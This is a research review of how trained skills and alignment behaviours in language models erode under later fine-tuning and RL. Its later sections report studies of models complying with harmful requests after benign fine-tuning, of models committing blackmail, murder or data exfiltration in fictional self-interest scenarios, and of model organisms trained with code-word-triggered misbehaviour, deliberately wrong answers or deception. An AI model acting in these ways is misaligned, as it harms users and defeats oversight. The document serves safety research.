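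Another attempt was inconclusive. Sheikh trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on solutions from gpt-oss-120b, hoping to study a case in which reasoning training improved accuracy, but accuracy fell. The one-epoch stage then reduced accuracy from 69.6% to 25.3% even in the model that had not been trained on the solutions. Without that control, the large losses in the trained models might have been mistaken for evidence of fragile reasoning.

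### How much weight the study can bear

The central finding is well supported within a narrow range. The drilled model did worse in every mathematics experiment that continued an old adapter, and the fresh-solution comparison rules out a shortage of problems as the cause on the 9-billion-weight model. However, all of the work is by one author and uses tasks whose answers a program can check, and no other group has repeated it yet.

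The study also doesn't show that models trained with the s1 or LIMO recipes are fragile. Those recipes train all of a model's weights, while Sheikh's reasoning training used only adapters. The base model was already near its ceiling, so the main experiments test whether reasoning it had before the reasoning training survives. On the AIME questions, that training lowered forced accuracy from 75.8% to about 70%. The study leaves open whether a real gain in accuracy would survive later training.

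Sheikh recorded the predictions and their numerical thresholds before each experiment and published the failures alongside the successes. Of the 70 original predictions, 50 held, 17 failed at least in part, and 3 were impossible to judge. Twelve of the failures concerned the number puzzle, which Sheikh treats as exploratory. Experiments added during revision tested 17 more predictions, of which 7 failed, including the prediction that the drilled model would remain fragile with a new adapter. The main predictions about repetition held.

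This record makes it unlikely that Sheikh chose the thresholds to suit the results, but it doesn't guarantee that the thresholds measured what they seemed to measure. For example, the prediction that the drilled model had lost its ability passed its test, but five updates of retraining then contradicted it.

### What another tester should copy

The most useful part of the design is the third model, which differs from the drilled model only in the suspected cause. A tester who suspects something else, such as the source of the training texts, can build a comparison model that differs only in that. If the two models without the suspected cause lose very different amounts in the later stage, comparing losses in that stage can't isolate the cause's effect.

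An untrained model should go through every later stage in the same software as the other models. Sheikh did this in the original experiments but not after the move to new software, and so couldn't tell why the answer-only test was so much more damaging in the new software. The handoff score should also be measured again after each change of software.

At least one later training stage should resemble what users will really do. The stress tests made the difference easier to study, but only the one-epoch stage showed that ordinary instruction tuning was enough to cause it and that starting a new adapter was enough to prevent it. If the model reasons, the results of every stage should include both free and forced scores.

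It also helps to decide in advance what will count as no difference. Sheikh used a margin of 3 points for several comparisons, so the claim that the fresh-solution model was unharmed could have failed. An interval that includes zero is weaker evidence of no harm, because a small or noisy test can produce one even when the loss is large.

The second set of drilled problems gave a very different result from the first, so other testers should repeat the whole experiment more often than Sheikh did, with new training examples as well as new random seeds. This need not be expensive for a model of this size. The paper's runs used roughly $2,500 of computing, and a tester with one model and one planned later stage would need only a fraction of those runs.

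## Warning signs that can be read before any later training

Sheikh's later stages were short, but others take much longer. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2025), each RL run took up to five days on an eight-GPU machine. A developer with twenty candidate models can't put them all through such a stage, so a measurement taken beforehand that predicted the outcome would save a lot of time.

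### Scores and held-out loss before RL

A model's score after SFT can be a poor predictor of its score after RL. Kang and colleagues varied the SFT data and the number of passes through it, gave every model the same RL, and averaged each model's accuracy over seven mathematics benchmarks. For a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights, the score after SFT explained only 43% of the variation in the score after RL. Eight passes through the same solutions gave a better score after SFT than two passes did, but a worse one after RL. For a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights, more SFT data raised the score after SFT substantially but left the score after RL about the same.

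The researchers propose two replacements. One is the loss on held-out worked solutions. With repeated passes over the training data, this loss eventually rose, a sign of overfitting, even though accuracy kept improving. Models with a higher loss gained less from RL. The other is *pass@64*, the chance that at least one of 64 attempts at a problem is right. The table shows how well each measurement ranked the models, using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if the predicted and actual orders match and 0 if they are unrelated.

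| What varied in SFT | Model | SFT score | Held-out loss | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of data and passes | Llama 3 8B | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Amount of data and passes | Mistral NeMo 12B | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Choice of examples | Llama 3 8B | 0.69 | not usable | 0.94 |
| Choice of examples | Mistral NeMo 12B | 0.70 | not usable | 0.98 |

Each row covers only 10 to 17 models, and a measure that ranks models well may still predict their final scores poorly. In the second row, pass@64 explained 57% of the variation in scores after RL, compared with 79% for held-out loss and 29% for the SFT score. All three figures changed a lot depending on which models the researchers used to fit the prediction.

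Held-out loss is marked "not usable" in the last two rows because each model learned from a different dataset, so its loss depends partly on how closely the held-out solutions resemble the ones it trained on. Held-out loss can also fail to show differences in durability at all, as it did with the music models that Feng and colleagues trained.

Their result doesn't contradict Kang's, because the later stages differ. Kang and colleagues trained on mathematics in both stages. Their measurements predict how much a model can still improve at a skill, but may not predict whether the skill survives training on something else.

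### Success within many attempts

To estimate pass@$k$, the tester samples $n$ answers to a problem, counts the $c$ correct ones, and calculates the chance that a random choice of $k$ answers includes at least one of them:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The benchmark score is the average over problems. If a model solves a problem in 4 of 256 attempts, its single-attempt accuracy is 1.6%, but its pass@64 is about 69%. GRPO, the RL method Kang and colleagues used, learns from a problem only if at least one sampled response is correct, so RL can reinforce even occasional successes.

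*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) provides independent support. It applied RL to checkpoints from different points in pretraining and found that those with a higher pass@$k$ before RL generally had a higher pass@$k$ afterward.

Scores after SFT predict the ranking after RL less reliably when the models were trained with different SFT methods. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*, trained models on logic puzzles with many variants of the SFT loss, followed by identical RL. One variant learned only from tokens to which the model already gave a fairly high probability. On a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion weights, this variant gave the best score after SFT and the worst after RL. Pass@$k$ with a large $k$ didn't always predict the order after RL either. Kang and colleagues had kept the loss function fixed and changed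 only the data and training settings, which may be why pass@64 worked better for them.

A close fit to the SFT data isn't always a bad sign. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), the benefit of later RL jumped after about 2,000 SFT steps, although the SFT score had improved only moderately. The benefit peaked at around 3,000 steps, and the model still responded well to RL even when it fitted the SFT data very closely.

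### Random changes to the weights

A tester who has the weights can also disturb them at random and measure the damage. Springer and colleagues used this test to investigate why longer pretraining had improved OLMo-1B but left it worse after instruction tuning. They added Gaussian noise to the weights:

$$\tilde{\theta} = \theta + \epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \gamma^2\Sigma)$$

Here $\Sigma$ describes how widely the weights were spread before pretraining began, so parts of the network that started with larger weights receive more noise. $\gamma$ sets the overall amount of noise. The tester scores the model with and without noise, ideally for several random draws of the noise and several values of $\gamma$. The test requires no training, and the tester doesn't have to guess what data the next developer will use.

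Springer and colleagues pretrained models with 15 to 90 million weights on 4 to 128 billion tokens, then added noise to the weights. The same amount of noise did more damage the longer a model had been pretrained. At first, the model improved faster than this damage grew, so its performance with noise still got better. Past a certain point, the damage grew faster, and further pretraining made the noisy model worse. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate produced the same pattern.

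Their linear model, which multiplies two $d \times d$ matrices, shows where the turning point comes from. Learning a feature of strength $\sigma$ removes an error of $\sigma^2$. It also makes the matrices larger, and since each matrix multiplies the noise in the other, the expected error from noise rises by $2d\gamma^2\sigma$. The net change is

$$2d\gamma^2\sigma - \sigma^2 = (2d\gamma^2 - \sigma)\,\sigma$$

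The feature is worth learning only if $\sigma$ exceeds $2d\gamma^2$. With $d = 100$ and $\gamma = 0.05$, the threshold is 0.5. During pretraining, the model learns strong features first, so it eventually reaches weaker ones that do more harm than good under noise.

The noise test would detect the lopsided two-weight network from the proof about unchanged models, because equal noise on both weights moves its output about seven times as far as the balanced network's. But one gradient step moved its output fifty times as far, and Adam's first step moved it five times as far. The test can therefore show which network is more sensitive, but not how much a given kind of training will change it.

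Noise is also an average over all directions, whereas fine-tuning moves the weights in particular ones. Near the end of pretraining, the gradient is small, and the rise in loss after a small change $\Delta$ to the weights is roughly

$$\frac{1}{2}\,\Delta^\top H\,\Delta$$

where the matrix $H$ describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Imagine one model with a curvature of 1 in both of two directions, and another with curvatures of 2 and 0. Equal noise in both directions damages them equally on average. An update along the first direction does twice as much damage to the second model, while an update along the other direction does it none.

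*Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (Watts, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the best evidence that sensitivity to noise in the weights is a useful warning sign. The study pretrained some models with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM). At each step, SAM moves the weights slightly in the direction that raises the loss, then uses the gradient calculated there to update the original weights. This favours weights that still work well after small changes. A 60-million-weight model trained with SAM on 192 billion tokens was less sensitive to noise than an ordinary one. After fine-tuning, when both had learned code equally well, the SAM model's loss on web text had risen by 0.1, compared with 0.5 for the ordinary model. Before fine-tuning, the SAM model's loss was similar or slightly worse.

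In an OLMo 2 model with a billion weights, using SAM during midtraining reduced the loss of benchmark performance from later mathematics training by 31%, and from 4-bit quantisation, which stores each weight with less precision, by 40%. The quantisation result suggested that the SAM model was more robust in general. But the paper reports no reduction in forgetting when the later data were about music. The researchers don't know why, and they say that finding a measurement that predicts robustness more directly is an open problem.

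Springer and colleagues point out that if a sensitive model can learn the new task at a lower learning rate, the smaller updates may offset its sensitivity. Both groups also measured the damage mainly on general web text, so their results concern what the models learned in pretraining. For a newly trained chemistry skill, the equivalent check is to run the chemistry test on the noisy copies, but there is less evidence that the result would predict how long the skill lasts.

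### Distance from the base model

Training can also move a model's outputs away from those of the model it started from. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, measured this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, averaged over prompts $x$ from the new task:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\sum_y \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}\right]$$

Here $\pi_0$ and $\pi$ are the probabilities that the original and trained models assign to each response $y$. Suppose any even digit is a correct answer, and the original model outputs "4" 60% of the time, "8" 30% and "5" 10%. One trained model outputs them 66%, 33% and 1% of the time, and another 1%, 98% and 1%. Both are right 99% of the time, but the divergence is 0.14 for the first and 2.33 for the second.

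The researchers trained a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, chemistry or tool use, with dozens of settings for both SFT and RL. At the same accuracy on the new task, the RL models kept more of their older abilities. To find out why, the researchers built a small version in which a network learned the even-and-odd task and gradually forgot how to recognise clothes. The divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, for SFT and RL alike, while measures of how far the weights had moved explained 34% to 58%. When the researchers chose SFT answers that kept the divergence as small as possible, SFT forgot even less than RL. The relationship was weaker in the language models, where the divergence explained 71% of the variation.

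This divergence is a sign of what the latest training stage has already done to older skills. If a developer trains a model on chemistry and finds a large divergence on chemistry questions, the model's French may have suffered, so a broad retest is worthwhile. The developer can't infer from the divergence whether the chemistry will survive the next stage. Sheikh's output shift estimates the same divergence, and neither output shift nor weight change predicted how much of its reasoning a drilled model would lose.

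Even for older skills, the relationship is weaker than the small experiment suggests. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.52 between divergence and forgetting across its models, methods and datasets, and some models with a larger divergence had forgotten less.

### One wording or several

Training records contain some warning signs. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024), researchers inserted new facts into the training of three OLMo-7B checkpoints, either by repeating the same text or by paraphrasing it. The models tended to forget the paraphrased facts more slowly than the repeated ones. Sheikh similarly found that fresh solutions made reasoning more durable than repeated solutions did.

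Model editing is an extreme case of learning from one wording. It changes selected weights to replace a single fact, such as making a model name Apple as the developer of Windows Mobile. Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, edited 50 facts in Llama 3 8B and then fine-tuned it on instructions. Every edit worked before fine-tuning. Afterwards, the model still gave 37% of the facts edited with ROME, a method that rewrites one layer, and 82% of those edited with MALMEN, which uses a second network to calculate the changes. Its recall of facts from pretraining hardly declined.

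In the older GPT-2 XL, the model's confidence in a fact before further training was a misleading sign of whether the fact would last. Answers edited in with ROME had a probability above 99%, while answers from pretraining averaged about 60%, yet the pretrained facts lasted longer. Wen and Zhang suggest that pretraining makes facts sturdier by presenting them in many wordings, and that editing stores them in too few layers. They tested the second idea and found that fine-tuning only layers far from the edit preserved more of the edited facts. In the September 2025 version of their paper, they only propose varied wording as an explanation, though Sheikh cites their work as showing that edits trained with paraphrases survive better.

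Sheikh's test with base-7 multiplication showed that training on several wordings doesn't guarantee durability. Durability also depends on the later training data. In GPT-2 XL, ROME's edits were the least durable under training on web text, film reviews or instructions, but the most durable under training on other short factual statements. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) also reports widely varying durability. In one Llama 2 model, the share of successful edits fell from 93% to 50% after LoRA fine-tuning, while in a GPT-2 XL model edited by another method it rose by 3 percentage points.

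### Choosing which models to test

If the next stage is RL on the same skill, Kang and colleagues suggest discarding models that have both a lower score and a higher held-out loss than another candidate, then ranking the rest by pass@$k$. If the next stage is fine-tuning on unknown data, the noise test is a reasonable way to rank checkpoints of the same design. Divergence from the base model can show which candidates most need their older skills retested widely, and training on repeated texts is a reason to test a model early.

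It is safer to check a warning sign on a few models before trusting it for the rest. Kang and colleagues put some of their Llama models through RL and used the results to predict those of the others. With three models, held-out loss explained 80% of the remaining variation on average, but the figure varied by 33 points depending on which three they chose. With five, the figure averaged 88% and varied by 9 points. The Qwen3 results show that this calibration has to be repeated for a different model family or kind of later training stage.

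None of these measurements includes the data the next developer will use, and the same edits or weights can do well under one dataset and badly under another. Bakman and colleagues also proved that signs based on outputs can't certify robustness. Random noise could miss a weakness in one direction, such as the one that a single training step on Alpaca exposed in their fragile Llama. A developer can still use these signs to rule out models, though a false alarm may eliminate a good one. Because false reassurance would put a fragile model into use, the developer should put the chosen model through the later training stage before relying on it.

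## Re-testing alignment behaviours after further training

Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests, tell the truth and avoid harming people in pursuit of a goal. These and other alignment behaviours need their own tests after each later training stage, because a model can lose one of them without losing any ability. A model that stops refusing dangerous requests still answers chemistry questions as well as before, and it may even seem more helpful.

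### Refusals after harmless fine-tuning

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, tested whether ordinary customers could weaken a model's refusals by accident. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model for one epoch on harmless instruction data. Then they gave each model 330 harmful requests in 11 categories, and GPT-4 rated the responses from 1 to 5. The table shows the percentage of responses that received the most harmful rating.

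| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5 | 31.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5 | 23.9 |
| Llama 2 | Alpaca | 0.3 | 16.1 |
| Llama 2 | Dolly | 0.6 | 12.1 |
| Llama 2 | LLaVA-Instruct (instructions about images) | 0 | 18.8 |

Each model's starting rates vary because each dataset comes with its own system prompt. For Llama 2, the researchers used the officially recommended settings, so careless training doesn't explain the damage. A higher learning rate and smaller batches generally made the damage worse. Refusals of requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning weakened more consistently than others, so a re-test should report each category separately.

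Mixing refusals into the fine-tuning data helped only partly. Adding 250 safety examples to Alpaca lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers after training from 31.8% to 21.8%. With 1,000 examples the rate was 22.1%, still four times what it was before fine-tuning.

Qi and colleagues suggest two possible causes. The model may forget its safety training, as it might forget anything else, or the later data may work against refusal because every example trains the model to do what the user asked. Under the second explanation, harmless data would weaken refusal more than it weakens knowledge of chemistry, because nothing in the data works against that knowledge.

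### Which harmless examples do the damage

Some harmless examples damage a model's safety much more than others. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports that training on 100 unusual examples from Alpaca raised a Llama 2 chat model's average harmfulness from 1.18 to 3.47 on a five-point scale. After training on 100 random examples, the average was 1.13. This suggests that a developer could protect refusals by removing the unusual examples from the training data.

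*When Safety Routing Breaks* suggests that removing the riskiest training data can reduce the damage to a model's safety behaviour but doesn't replace a re-test. The study used three versions of a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion weights, two of them with extra safety training. After further training on 100 random Alpaca examples, the versions complied with 63% to 83% of harmful requests. When the researchers instead chose the 100 examples whose gradients least resembled those of harmful training data, compliance was still 53% to 55%. With a second method of choosing low-risk examples, it was 62% to 71%, and one version complied more often than it had after training on random examples.

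Random examples did a lot of harm in one study but none in the other, perhaps partly because the models differed. *When Safety Routing Breaks* also trained all the weights at a learning rate of 0.00005 in batches of 20, close to the settings that had done the most damage in 2023. General abilities suffered too at these settings. The ordinary Llama 3.1 model's score on MMLU, the general-knowledge test, fell from 68.6% to 55.0% after only 100 examples, so a capability check would have shown a problem.

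Training with a LoRA adapter is gentler, which makes the loss of refusals harder to notice. After LoRA training on 100 Alpaca examples, the ordinary model complied with 2.4% of harmful requests, down from 6.2% before training. After 5,000 examples, it complied with 44.8%. Yet its MMLU score was 65.3%, only 3.3 points below the original, and its score on BoolQ, a reading test, had risen by 2.5 points. A developer who checked only these two benchmarks would probably have accepted the model, and one who tested refusals only after a 100-example trial would have accepted the recipe.

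The lost refusals were easy to restore. After training on 100 Alpaca examples, ten safety examples were enough to bring compliance with harmful requests back to zero. After training on 5,000 Alpaca examples, 50 safety examples were enough. Without any retraining, making each response begin with an apology cut compliance from 85.7% to 34.9% in one safety-trained version and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the other. The researchers conclude that the model still detects harmful requests, but that detecting one no longer leads it to refuse.

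The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. An opening apology is already the start of a refusal, and the ten safety examples may have taught the behaviour again, as may also have happened with the refusals that Zheng and colleagues restored. The researchers also copied the final layer's internal signal from the safe model into the damaged one, which restored 97% of the preference for refusing. This result was nearly guaranteed because almost no computation follows the final layer.

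Anyone who repairs refusals in this way should also test the model on harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything would score perfectly on a test of only harmful ones.

### A wash-out experiment

De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, studied a broader kind of restraint. They used two versions of Qwen3-32B from earlier work on Model-Spec Midtraining, a method that teaches a model a written specification of how it should think and act. The specification drew on the philosophical idea of impermanence and was meant to reduce self-interested behaviour. One version was trained on synthetic documents (midtraining) and then on answers by Claude that applied the specification (SFT). The other had only the SFT.

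The test puts a model in fictional situations where it could serve its own interests through murder or exfiltration (secretly sending data out of a system). The misalignment rate is the average of the murder and exfiltration rates. The original Qwen model had a misalignment rate of roughly 40% to 46%. In one comparison at handoff, the rate was 12.3% for the SFT-only model and 4.3% for the midtrained model.

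De la Fuente and Conmy then trained both models on harmless general instructions paired with Qwen's own answers. None of this material concerned the specification. They call the erosion of a trained behaviour under such training *wash-out*, and measure it as a share of the original improvement:

$$\text{share lost} = \frac{m_t - m_0}{m_{\text{base}} - m_0}$$

Here $m_0$ is the misalignment rate at handoff, $m_t$ is the rate after some further training, and $m_{\text{base}}$ is the original model's rate. If the original rate was 42% and alignment training had lowered it to 10%, a rise to 38% would mean that 88% of that reduction had been lost.

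At its worst point, the SFT-only model had lost 88% of its improvement, and the midtrained model had lost 39%. Midtraining seems to have made the behaviour more durable, much as early exposure did for musical ability in Feng and colleagues' experiments. But it also gave the model more total training on the specification, so the comparison can't show whether the behaviour lasted because the model learned it earlier or more thoroughly.

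Each curve comes from a single training run. The error bars reflect only evaluation uncertainty, and the murder test used three versions of its scenario, with 100 responses to each. The gap between 88% and 39% is large enough to take seriously, but another seed or set of scenarios could change both figures considerably. De la Fuente and Conmy treat the result as strong evidence of the direction of the effect, but not as a precise estimate.

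Averaging the two behaviours also hides a difference between them. At handoff, the midtrained model had a lower exfiltration rate than the SFT-only model (0% compared with 20.0%) but a higher murder rate (8.7% compared with 4.7%). A developer who cares most about one of these behaviours would need to track it separately.

### Why a capability check would have passed both models

The alignment training had damaged the models' scientific reasoning. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the original Qwen model scored about 70%, the midtrained model 56.6% and the SFT-only model 46.0%. Some of the drop in models like these came from responses that never reached a final answer. Both models' GPQA scores recovered during the later harmless training.

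A developer who compared GPQA scores before and after this stage would have seen both models improve and found no reason for concern. The scores would not have shown that one model had lost 88% of its restraint and the other 39%. The higher scores and the loss of restraint probably had the same cause. The training data were Qwen's own answers, so they may have moved each model back towards the original Qwen, which was better at science but behaved worse.

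The order of training matters. De la Fuente and Conmy mixed Qwen's own answers to general instructions into the alignment training from the start, making up about 23% of the examples. Over three runs, the models averaged 68.7% on GPQA, with a misalignment rate of 4.0%. When similar answers came in a separate stage after the alignment training, GPQA was 71.2%, but the misalignment rate returned to 41.0%. The results for the separate stage come from an older run with a different training history, so the exact gap is uncertain. Still, a developer who adds a final stage to repair lost abilities should expect it to affect alignment behaviours too.

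As in Sheikh's study, the choice of adapter mattered. Continuing to train the adapter that held the trained behaviour eroded the behaviour more than merging that adapter into the model and training a new one, or training all the weights at a low learning rate.

Re-testing behaviour also poses measurement problems that a multiple-choice test avoids. An earlier grader, GPT-4.1, counted about twice as many murders as the final grading method, and the error varied between models. In another comparison, two models seemed to differ by 8.3 points when the researchers tested them in separate sessions, but by only 0.2 points in the same session. The tester should therefore score the handoff model again in the same session as the updated one, as after a change of software.

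### Anthropic's and OpenAI's results after RL

The experiments so far used SFT as the later stage. Anthropic and OpenAI have both tested whether alignment training on synthetic documents survives RL, and *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) calls the overall evidence on robustness to post-training mixed.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes training Anthropic models on fictional stories about AIs that behave well and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of the values and character it wants Claude to have. In one experiment, training on both reduced the rate at which a model blackmailed someone in a fictional scenario from 65% to 19%, although the documents weren't about blackmail.

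One experiment tested whether the gains from training on constitutional documents last, using four versions of a model in the class of Claude Haiku, Anthropic's small model. The first had only general SFT. The other three trained on the documents first, then had either general SFT, SFT on harmlessness, or SFT on questions about the model's values. All four then went through the same RL. The versions trained on the documents kept their advantage in tests of blackmail and similar temptations, tests on the constitution, and an automated audit of behaviour.

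However, the RL used environments that reward harmless behaviour, which the researchers chose because these were the most likely to reduce misalignment. Even the version trained without the documents improved. The result shows that the documents gave the model an advantage that lasted through further alignment training, but not that the advantage would survive training aimed at something else, which the wash-out experiment was meant to test.

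Some indirect evidence suggests that it might. Kutasov and colleagues have applied these methods to every production Claude model since Opus 4.5 and seen improvements, and Opus 4.5 scored zero on the misalignment scenarios. But production models also received many other changes to their data and rewards, so the documents may not have caused these results.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) built on *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which had found that synthetic documents about AI behaviour could make a model more or less aligned. OpenAI used three copies of a model about the size of its reasoning model o4-mini. One copy trained on 230,000 documents in which AIs choose the aligned action, another trained on 230,000 in which AIs choose the misaligned action, and the third skipped this stage. All three then received SFT and RL on mathematics, coding and reasoning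 questions, with no safety training.

On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the copies still ranked as expected after RL, with the aligned one first and the misaligned one last, though the differences were smaller than in the original study. On most chat tests, the aligned and misaligned copies scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the copy without the documents. On tasks where the model acts as an agent, the three copies' average scores didn't differ significantly.

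The copy trained on documents about misbehaving AIs even did better than the aligned copy on one chat test, though it did worse on a blackmail test. OpenAI suggests that documents of either kind may make alignment more prominent to the model, which then learns good behaviour more easily during RL. This would explain why both kinds sometimes helped, but OpenAI didn't test it.

One of the original researchers read the results more favourably, replying that effects close to the documents had survived heavy RL. Both document-trained copies had also improved on several chat tests and on some agent tasks that resembled the documents. The researcher agreed that agent tasks showed no broad improvement and that making alignment more prominent probably explained most of the effect, but added that the documents had taken only about three days to create, for a narrow experiment, so better ones might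 do more.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as wash-out. OpenAI writes in its summary that the effects of the misaligned documents tend to disappear after reasoning training. But its detailed results show that a clear gap remained on the questions closest to the documents, and that the aligned copy's scores on those questions stayed level or fell slightly during RL. The weak results on agent tasks could mean that RL erased an effect or that the documents never had one there. Showing wash-out would require a score on the same agent tasks from before RL.

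### What else differs between the two results

The type of RL is an obvious explanation for the two laboratories' different results, but much else in the experiments differed.

| | Kutasov and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Claude's constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs | Scenarios in which AIs choose a good or a bad action |
| Model | Class of Claude Haiku | Similar to o4-mini |
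| SFT before RL | General chat and agent data, harmlessness, or the model's values | Reasoning, without safety training |
| RL | Harmlessness | Mathematics, coding and reasoning questions |
| Tests | Temptation scenarios, knowledge and values, automated audit | Multiple-choice questions, chat and agent tasks |
| Effect after RL | Clear gains on all three kinds of test | Clear near the documents, weak or inconsistent elsewhere |

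The documents may matter as much as the RL. Anthropic's documents describe the model's own intended character and give reasons for it, whereas OpenAI's example documents are about other AIs, with names such as Astra. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved better in a test scenario when the AI in it was called Claude than when it had another name. A model may therefore learn how some AIs behave without thinking the description applies to itself.

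The SFT before RL may also matter. Anthropic trained some versions on examples of the behaviour that the documents described, which could have helped the model connect the two. OpenAI left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents, but developers usually include it, so the experiment is less like the training of a normal product.

To separate these explanations, someone would have to train one model on each set of documents, put copies of both through each kind of RL, and run all the tests before and after. If the effects of both sets survived harmlessness RL but not capability RL, the later stage would be the likely cause. If the effects of Anthropic's documents survived both kinds of RL, their content would be a better explanation.

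If any training stage uses material like the test, a good score after further training may show only that the model has retained behaviour specific to that test. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios similar to its blackmail test, and the model's blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but it still misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training.

### Beneficial behaviour after harmful fine-tuning

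RL can also instil aligned behaviour instead of eroding it. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained an OpenAI model with RL, using 5% of the data to reward traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. The model outperformed one given the same amount of ordinary RL on 44 of 53 other tests of alignment and benefit to users.

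The researchers then tried to undo the result by fine-tuning the model to give inaccurate or unsafe medical advice, and they gave the same training to a model that had received no RL. Earlier work had found that such narrow training can make a model misbehave in many unrelated areas, an effect called emergent misalignment. The table shows how far each model's scores fell, on scales from 0 to 1.

| Test | Fall without RL | Fall after beneficial-trait RL |
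|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Questions about the model's goals and values | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's Model Spec | 0.27 | 0.16 |

Both models became much worse at giving medical advice, so the RL model had learned from the harmful data. But its bad behaviour spread less to other areas. On the three tests unrelated to health, its scores fell by an average of 0.10, compared with 0.36 for the other model.

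The experiment doesn't show that the beneficial data caused this resistance. The comparison model had no RL, so any large amount of RL might have had the same effect, as Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge. The model with ordinary RL would have been the right control, and they had already trained it for their other tests.

They did use that control when they tried to change the models' behaviour with prompts instead of training. Prompting the models to give bad medical guidance lowered the ordinary RL model's average score from 0.395 to 0.144, and the beneficial-trait model's from 0.455 to about 0.336. The beneficial data therefore seemed to help against harmful prompts, but this is not evidence that its effect survives further training, because the prompts left the weights unchanged.

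Harmful fine-tuning is also an unusual later stage, because it resembles tampering and most later training has no harmful aim. A behaviour that survives fine-tuning on bad medical advice could still fade during long training on harmless coding data.

### Research models trained to misbehave

Researchers sometimes train a model to misbehave so they can test methods for detecting or removing the misbehaviour. They call such a model a *model organism*. It might insult the user whenever a code word appears in the prompt, or deliberately give wrong answers to hard mathematics problems. If the misbehaviour is to stand in for a problem in a real model, it shouldn't vanish as soon as anyone trains the model on something else.

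One group of researchers gave models 15 different hidden bad behaviours, then trained them to answer everyday questions in the style of a pirate. This training was *untargeted*, meaning that its examples contained neither code words nor the bad behaviour. When the bad behaviour came only from a fixed instruction in the prompt, the pirate training removed it without reducing the models' mathematics scores. Behaviour trained in with a LoRA adapter was also fragile, especially if the pirate training continued to update the same adapter. Behaviour trained into all the weights was more durable, falling by only about a quarter by the time the models' mathematics scores had dropped by 10%.

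The behaviour might be fragile only because the model learned it last. To test this, the same researchers trained a model on the answers to MMLU and then on pirate responses. The model kept most of the answers, so being learned last isn't enough to make something fragile. But memorised answers are simpler than a behaviour, so this result doesn't completely rule out the explanation.

This fragility weakens research on safety methods. If a new method removes deception from a model organism, but pirate training would have removed it too, the experiment gives no evidence that the method is better than ordinary training, or that it would work on a real model whose deception was harder to remove.

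Fragility can also mislead auditors, because some auditing methods fine-tune a deceptive model before questioning it. Basani, Tan and Li, in *brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work*, warn that this fine-tuning may erase the deception it is supposed to reveal. If it does, the auditor gets honest answers and concludes that the method works, when the fine-tuning has only removed the deception.

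Unfamiliar training data may be part of the problem. Alpaca's answers differ from those a modern model would write, so learning to imitate them may require larger changes to the weights. Training on the model's own answers might do less damage, but De la Fuente and Conmy used Qwen's own answers in their wash-out experiment, and the SFT-only model still lost most of its improvement.

The rate of misbehaviour at handoff is also a poor guide to how well a model organism represents a real model. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) compares two models that showed the same trained quirk 71% of the time, although one answered ordinary questions normally and the other repeated itself. Across 19 such models, one tool for reading a model's internal signals worked better on those that had kept more of their general ability. A conclusion about the tool could therefore depend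 on how the researchers had trained the models.

In Bakman and colleagues' fragile models, by contrast, a harmless update brought out bad behaviour instead of removing it. In both cases, a score measured before the update would be misleading. Researchers who use a model organism should first put a copy through untargeted training and report how much of the misbehaviour and general ability remain. Any method they then test for removing the misbehaviour should have to do better than the untargeted training did.

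## Designing regression checks for a pipeline with many stages

In *ACLArena*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen3 base model with 8 billion weights in four stages: mathematics, searching for facts, customer service for an online shop, and following precise instructions. They ran the same tests after every stage. Accuracy on their main search test, Natural Questions, was 45.2% after the search stage, 14.6% after the customer service stage and 33.5% at the end.

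| Test | Base model | After mathematics | After search | After shop | After instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (AIME 2026) | 6.5 | 25.8 | 23.3 | 6.0 | 10.2 |
| Search (Natural Questions) | 13.3 | 22.0 | 45.2 | 14.6 | 33.5 |
| Shop (retail tasks) | 3.5 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 34.0 | 29.6 |
| Instructions (IFEval) | 46.0 | 43.3 | 39.8 | 41.3 | 84.8 |

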